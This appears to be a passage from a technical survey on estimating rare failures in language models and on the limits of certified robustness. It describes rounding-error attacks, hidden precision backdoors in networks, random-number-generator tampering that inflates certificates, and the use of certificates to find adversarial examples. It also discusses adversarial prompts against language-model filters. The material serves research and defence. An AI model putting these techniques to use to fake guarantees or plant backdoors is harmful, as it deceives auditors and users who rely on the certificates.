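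They tested methods for estimating how often transformers with one, two and four layers output a particular target token. They drew each input token independently from a stated distribution, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and the model always output its most probable next token. They chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured these with 2³² random inputs, and allowed each method only 2¹⁶. The smallest measured probabilities are rough, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 2³² inputs.

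Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the target is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) the new one, each input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a failure requires three particular tokens, each of which has a 1% chance of appearing in its position, so that the failure has probability 10⁻⁶. If the new distribution raises each chance to 50%, one input in eight fails, each failure has weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the average over all inputs is again 10⁻⁶.

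A good q is hard to find. One of Wu and Hilton's methods raises the probability of tokens that make the target more likely according to the gradient. It treats each position separately, so it can miss failures that depend on a combination of tokens. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, proposing replacements with a step adapted from GCG. If either method finds no failing input, its estimate is zero.

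Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of failure without needing an input that causes one. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores, and calculates the estimate from the distribution's tail. The simplest version records how far the target's score is below the highest score. If this gap is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the probability that it closes is Φ(−5), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

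A more elaborate version splits each vector of final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, which turns 2¹⁶ real vectors into 2³² artificial ones. But uncorrelated quantities are not necessarily independent, so the estimate can be biased. Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and importance sampling generally did better of the two.

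Extrapolation could still be useful in training. Suppose a developer trains a model to minimise the estimated probability of some bad behaviour. With importance sampling, the estimate comes from failing inputs that a search has found, so training lowers the failure rate on those inputs. This is essentially adversarial training, with the search distribution as the attacker, so adversarial training is a special case of minimising a probability estimate. An extrapolated estimate can be positive, and can guide training, even when no search has found a failing input.

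This might help with failures that are too hard to find, but the true probability is not guaranteed to fall with the estimate. Catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training is the same kind of failure.

Comparing estimators is difficult. Wu and Hilton score an estimate by the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate, with a loss of r − ln r − 1. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so before scoring they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

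Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + s)^(−a) dt.

The small number s > 0 prevents the loss from becoming infinite. The exponent a sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates, and values above 1.5 penalise underestimates more. Setting s = 0 and a = 2 gives exactly Wu and Hilton's loss.

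Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator that calculates the probability of failure in stages. It simulates activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target, generates variations of these, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one in ten passes at each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, the method that recombines activations could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that method. Neither method gives a confidence interval or a bound, and nobody has shown that their accuracy on tiny transformers carries over to large models.

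### Chosen prompts and random prompts

Few of these results hold against an adversary who chooses the prompt:

| Result | What the adversary may choose | Where chance or an assumption enters |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Any added tokens within the limit, around a request that the filter flags | Only in the filter, if it is random |
| Token masking, with the corrected condition | Any replacements within the radius | Sampling error in the vote |
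| SmoothLLM and DR-Smoothing | Only prompts that meet the assumed failure or refusal rate | Random edits, and the assumed rate |
| *BEAVER* and Nazeri and colleagues, for one prompt | Nothing, since the prompt is fixed | The model's random choice of tokens |
| *BEAVER* and *Lumos*, over a distribution | Nothing | The random choice of prompts, and sampling error |
| Low probability estimation | Nothing | The random choice of inputs, and the estimator's error |

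For the last three rows, a proof of danger also holds in the worst case. If at least 42% of a set of prompts are risky, an adversary who can choose from that set can certainly find a risky one. A proof that failures are rare does not hold in the worst case, because the adversary can submit one of the rare failing prompts every time.

In principle, a small enough failure rate would rule out such prompts. If every 20-token suffix is equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so a proven failure rate below that would mean that no suffix causes a failure. Current estimators have been tested down to 10⁻⁹.

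## What certificates leave open to an attacker

A system can be insecure even if its certificates are valid. Each proof covers one model and one set of changes, and usually assumes exact arithmetic, so an attacker can target other parts of the system, try changes outside that set, or exploit rounding errors. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates currently risk providing more "security theater" than security.

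### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the present label is correct. Suppose the base classifier ignores the image and returns "cat" three times out of four, so that the smoothed classifier always answers "cat". With σ = 0.5, every image gets a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.34. On CIFAR-10, where one image in ten shows a cat, this classifier certifies every image and gets 10% of them right. Its certified accuracy would reveal the problem, but computing that requires correct labels, which a deployed system doesn't have.

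An input that an attacker has already changed can still get a certificate. The linear classifier from earlier, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, has a certified radius of 0.4 at (1, 1). If an attacker moves the input by 0.8 to (0.52, 0.36), the score changes from 2 to −2. The new label is wrong, and its certified radius is again 0.4.

An attacker can change an input's label and still have the altered input certified only by moving it farther than the certified radius. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that if a system certifies each input it receives at a radius at least as large as the attacker's budget, every certified input has the same label as the original, because the original lies inside the certified ball. They conclude that a certified input is not an adversarial example, though its label may still be wrong if the model misclassified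 the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label can't change if the attacker stays within the certified radius, but they doubt that real attackers will respect such a limit.

Checking inputs on arrival also lets an attacker cause rejections. An attacker with budget ε can reduce an input's certified radius by up to ε, so a clean input needs a radius of 2ε to be sure of passing a check at radius ε after an attack. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5 certified 46% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Apart from sampling error, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot make it misclassify any of the 46%. But if the system rejects inputs that it cannot certify at 0.5, only the 37% are sure to get an answer. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful.

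### Certificates as information for attackers

Certificates can also help attackers find adversarial examples. An attacker who knows the certified radius around an input can avoid searching inside it. After finding an adversarial example, the attacker can move it back towards the original input by up to the certified radius around that example without losing the wrong label.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this principle to build an attack, which they tested mainly against smoothed classifiers. They report that it produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD. On ImageNet at the same noise level, it was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for PGD. However, the new attack succeeded on only 63% of ImageNet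 images, while PGD succeeded on 82%. Each median covers only successful attacks, so part of the difference may come from PGD's success on harder images.

Adversarial examples outside the certified radius do not invalidate a certificate, but attacks often succeed not far beyond that radius. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) cites Cohen and colleagues' finding that attacks on their ImageNet classifier had a 17% chance of success at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

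Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. The system would also have to withhold the vote shares and release only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius. This would make attacks harder, but a determined attacker could still train a substitute model and study that. Secrecy would not hinder a white-box attacker, who can compute the certificates from the model. The recommendation also conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, because it relies on secrecy to protect inputs that the certificate does not cover.

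### Rotations, colour and meaning

Many changes that hardly affect what a picture shows are far outside any ℓ₂ ball that current methods can certify. With σ = 1 and 100,000 draws, for example, smoothing cannot certify a radius above 3.81. If an ImageNet-sized picture is black on its left half and white on its right, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 672 values from one extreme to the other, an ℓ₂ distance of 25.9. Raising a photograph's red channel by 10 levels out of 255 gives a distance of 8.8, and raising all three channels by 10 gives 15.2.

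Some of these changes can have their own certificates. Mangal and colleagues point to methods that describe a rotation by its angle and then bound the angle the way other methods bound pixel changes. Such a certificate might cover every rotation up to ten degrees, but it would not cover a rotation combined with a change of colour unless the capability set included both.

A set of all images with the same meaning as the original would be more useful, but nobody knows how to define one formally. Mangal and colleagues point out that if a second network were used to check whether two images are similar, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

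We have little direct evidence of how certified models behave under changes such as rotation or recolouring. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that training for ℓp robustness can also improve robustness to other changes. Cullen and colleagues cite work on rotations and translations, and warn that ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover them. Neither group tested certified networks on rotated or recoloured images, and certified accuracy in an ℓp ball can't be converted into accuracy on such images. Certified accuracy also doesn't measure resistance to the other attacks that Cullen and colleagues list, such as stealing the model or planting a backdoor during training.

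### Rounding errors

Even inside the capability set, a certificate can fail because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, or if the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that rounding matters both in the program that computes the certificate and in the network itself.

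Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding errors to attack certified classifiers. They moved inputs towards the decision boundary by almost exactly the certified radius, then tried many nearby values that a computer can represent. The radius formula for a linear classifier is exact, so no attack within the radius should succeed, but theirs succeeded against about half of a set of random linear classifiers. When they measured the perturbation's length with a guaranteed upper bound instead of an ordinary rounded calculation, the success rate was about 5%.

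They also found 9,671 adversarial images for an ordinarily trained MNIST network and tested whether a verifier based on an optimisation solver would certify radii that included them. It wrongly certified 1,531. In this test they measured lengths only with ordinary rounding, so some of these errors may come from the measurement.

Many of the violations are too small to matter in practice, and some appear only in the 13th decimal place. But the error depends on the model and the data, and it reached about 1,000 in one artificial example with very large inputs. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is therefore not a reliable fix. Jin and colleagues instead replace every number in the calculation with an interval, round its ends outwards, and report the lowest possible radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

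Verifying the network as it runs is harder. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave an MNIST network hidden backdoors that respond to the computing environment. A neuron that calculates a sum like the one above can detect the precision or the order of addition. One of the resulting networks had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics card, had 0.11% accuracy when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

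All eight verifiers tested missed the precision backdoor and the best-hidden of three backdoors based on the order of addition. Missing the second is less worrying because it never activated in any of the eight environments tried. The attack also requires a malicious supplier to build the backdoor into the network, whereas ordinary robustness certificates assume that the attacker controls only the input.

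Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network, though they do not offer a complete solution. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that verifying a floating-point network requires knowing the order of all its operations. This is hard to guarantee on parallel hardware because the order can change from run to run. For Lipschitz networks, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* presents the first check that accounts for rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network.

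Floating-point rounding can make a randomized smoothing certificate false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a classifier that takes a single number x and returns 1 if (x − a) + a, when computed, equals x exactly, with a = 210/255. The equality holds practically every time when x is a plus noise, but only 46% of the time when x is 0 plus noise. With σ = 0.5, the usual Clopper–Pearson procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, although the label changes at 0, only 0.82 away.

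The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around nearby inputs. Rounding leaves a trace of the original number in each noisy value, and in high dimensions the overlap almost disappears. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein found another that differs by at most 2/255 per pixel value but shares at most about two in ten million of its noisy copies. They also built a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance.

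The proposed solution is to round noisy images to whole brightness levels and draw the rounded values directly, with probabilities computed to high precision. On the one-input example, this certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. On ordinary image classifiers, certified accuracy hardly changed, so there is no sign that rounding errors had inflated the published results. Reusing the same noise for every image, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. With fresh noise, it took 31.7 seconds.

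### What the attacker may know about the noise

Reusing noise is fine for a fixed test set, but an attacker who knows the draws in advance can search for an input on which they give a false certificate. The smoothing certificate's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, σ and the number of draws, as long as the individual draws stay unknown. It guarantees that, for each input, sampling gives a false certificate with probability at most α, which is weaker than guaranteeing that, with probability 1 − α, one set of draws works for every input at once.

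The smoothing theorem still holds for the exact vote, which doesn't depend on any sample. But a deployed system estimates that vote from perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input. If the attacker knows the noise, the estimate is an ordinary deterministic classifier, and the theorem gives no certified radius for it. The system should therefore draw fresh, unpredictable noise after each input arrives. The base classifier's output also must not depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards, which can produce false certificates.

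The noise must also have the right distribution. Dahiya and colleagues tested an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator. They modified NumPy's default generator and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 draws each at σ = 0.25. The most extreme modification made all the noise positive, and one certified radius came out 81 times too large. No radius can exceed 0.80 with 10,000 draws at this noise level, so the true radius for that image must have been below 0.01. For 18% of the images, the radius more than doubled.

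Subtler changes were harder to detect and had less effect. The subtlest version of one attack more than doubled the certified radius for 4% of images, increased it about sixfold at most, and passed a standard test for Gaussian noise. NIST's test suite for random number generators detected it reliably only with samples of more than 100,000 bits, although the recommended minimum for the most sensitive tests is 100 bits. Dahiya and colleagues want standards that test the distribution a machine-learning program uses. Cryptographers mainly need random numbers to be unpredictable, but smoothing also requires their distribution to be accurate.

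### The case for ℓp certification

Mangal and colleagues accept many of the objections to ℓp certificates. They note that the ℓp attacker is too weak because real attackers are not confined to an ℓp bound, and too strong because real attackers may not control every pixel. They still regard ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, much as Carlini and colleagues defended ℓp attack tests.

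This alone does not call for certificates, since a network without one may still be robust. Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is justified because it ends the cycle of attack and repair. Once a network has a valid certificate, no future attack inside the set can succeed, so nobody needs to test the network against each new method. The rounding attacks show that the cycle can continue against the software that issues certificates, but flaws in that software have been easier to fix than the networks' own vulnerability.

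They also cite evidence that robust models transfer better to new tasks, make predictions that are easier to interpret, and perform better on unfamiliar data. Some of this evidence comes from adversarial training, so a developer could get these benefits without a certificate. Another argument draws on some studies of vision-based control, in which models were more accurate on inputs where they were robust, and the higher accuracy allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole system.

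In principle, certification need not reduce accuracy. If inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart, some function classifies them all correctly and has a Lipschitz certificate that gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that such a function may be hard to learn. Even the largest LipNeXt network, trained more than two years later, certifies far fewer ImageNet images than it classifies correctly.

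The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues concede that even partial protection can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent. They call for research on how users understand certificates. Until someone does that research, it is hard to say whether the complacency would outweigh the protection.

### Certificates in practice

Few organisations seem to use certified defences. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these defences were "not widely adopted", even though companies were deploying models vulnerable to adversarial examples. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues described certification research as still at "low levels of technology readiness".

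Cullen and colleagues blame this partly on a lack of information practitioners could use. A radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know whether images of other classes lie within that distance. Computing requirements are also hard to compare, because smoothing needs many runs of the network, which can be spread over many machines, while bound propagation needs a lot of memory on one machine. An annual competition for neural network verifiers compares speed and success rates under common conditions, but doesn't include smoothing or Lipschitz methods. Cullen and colleagues suggest a shared, audited code library like OpenDP, which did much to make differential privacy usable.

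They also note that existing frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, treat security as a process of continuous monitoring and assessment. A certificate could be one piece of evidence in that process, though small organisations might record it only to satisfy an auditor. Voráček and Hein wanted to close the loophole that allows fake certificates partly because they expected regulators to start checking certified robustness under the EU's AI Act.
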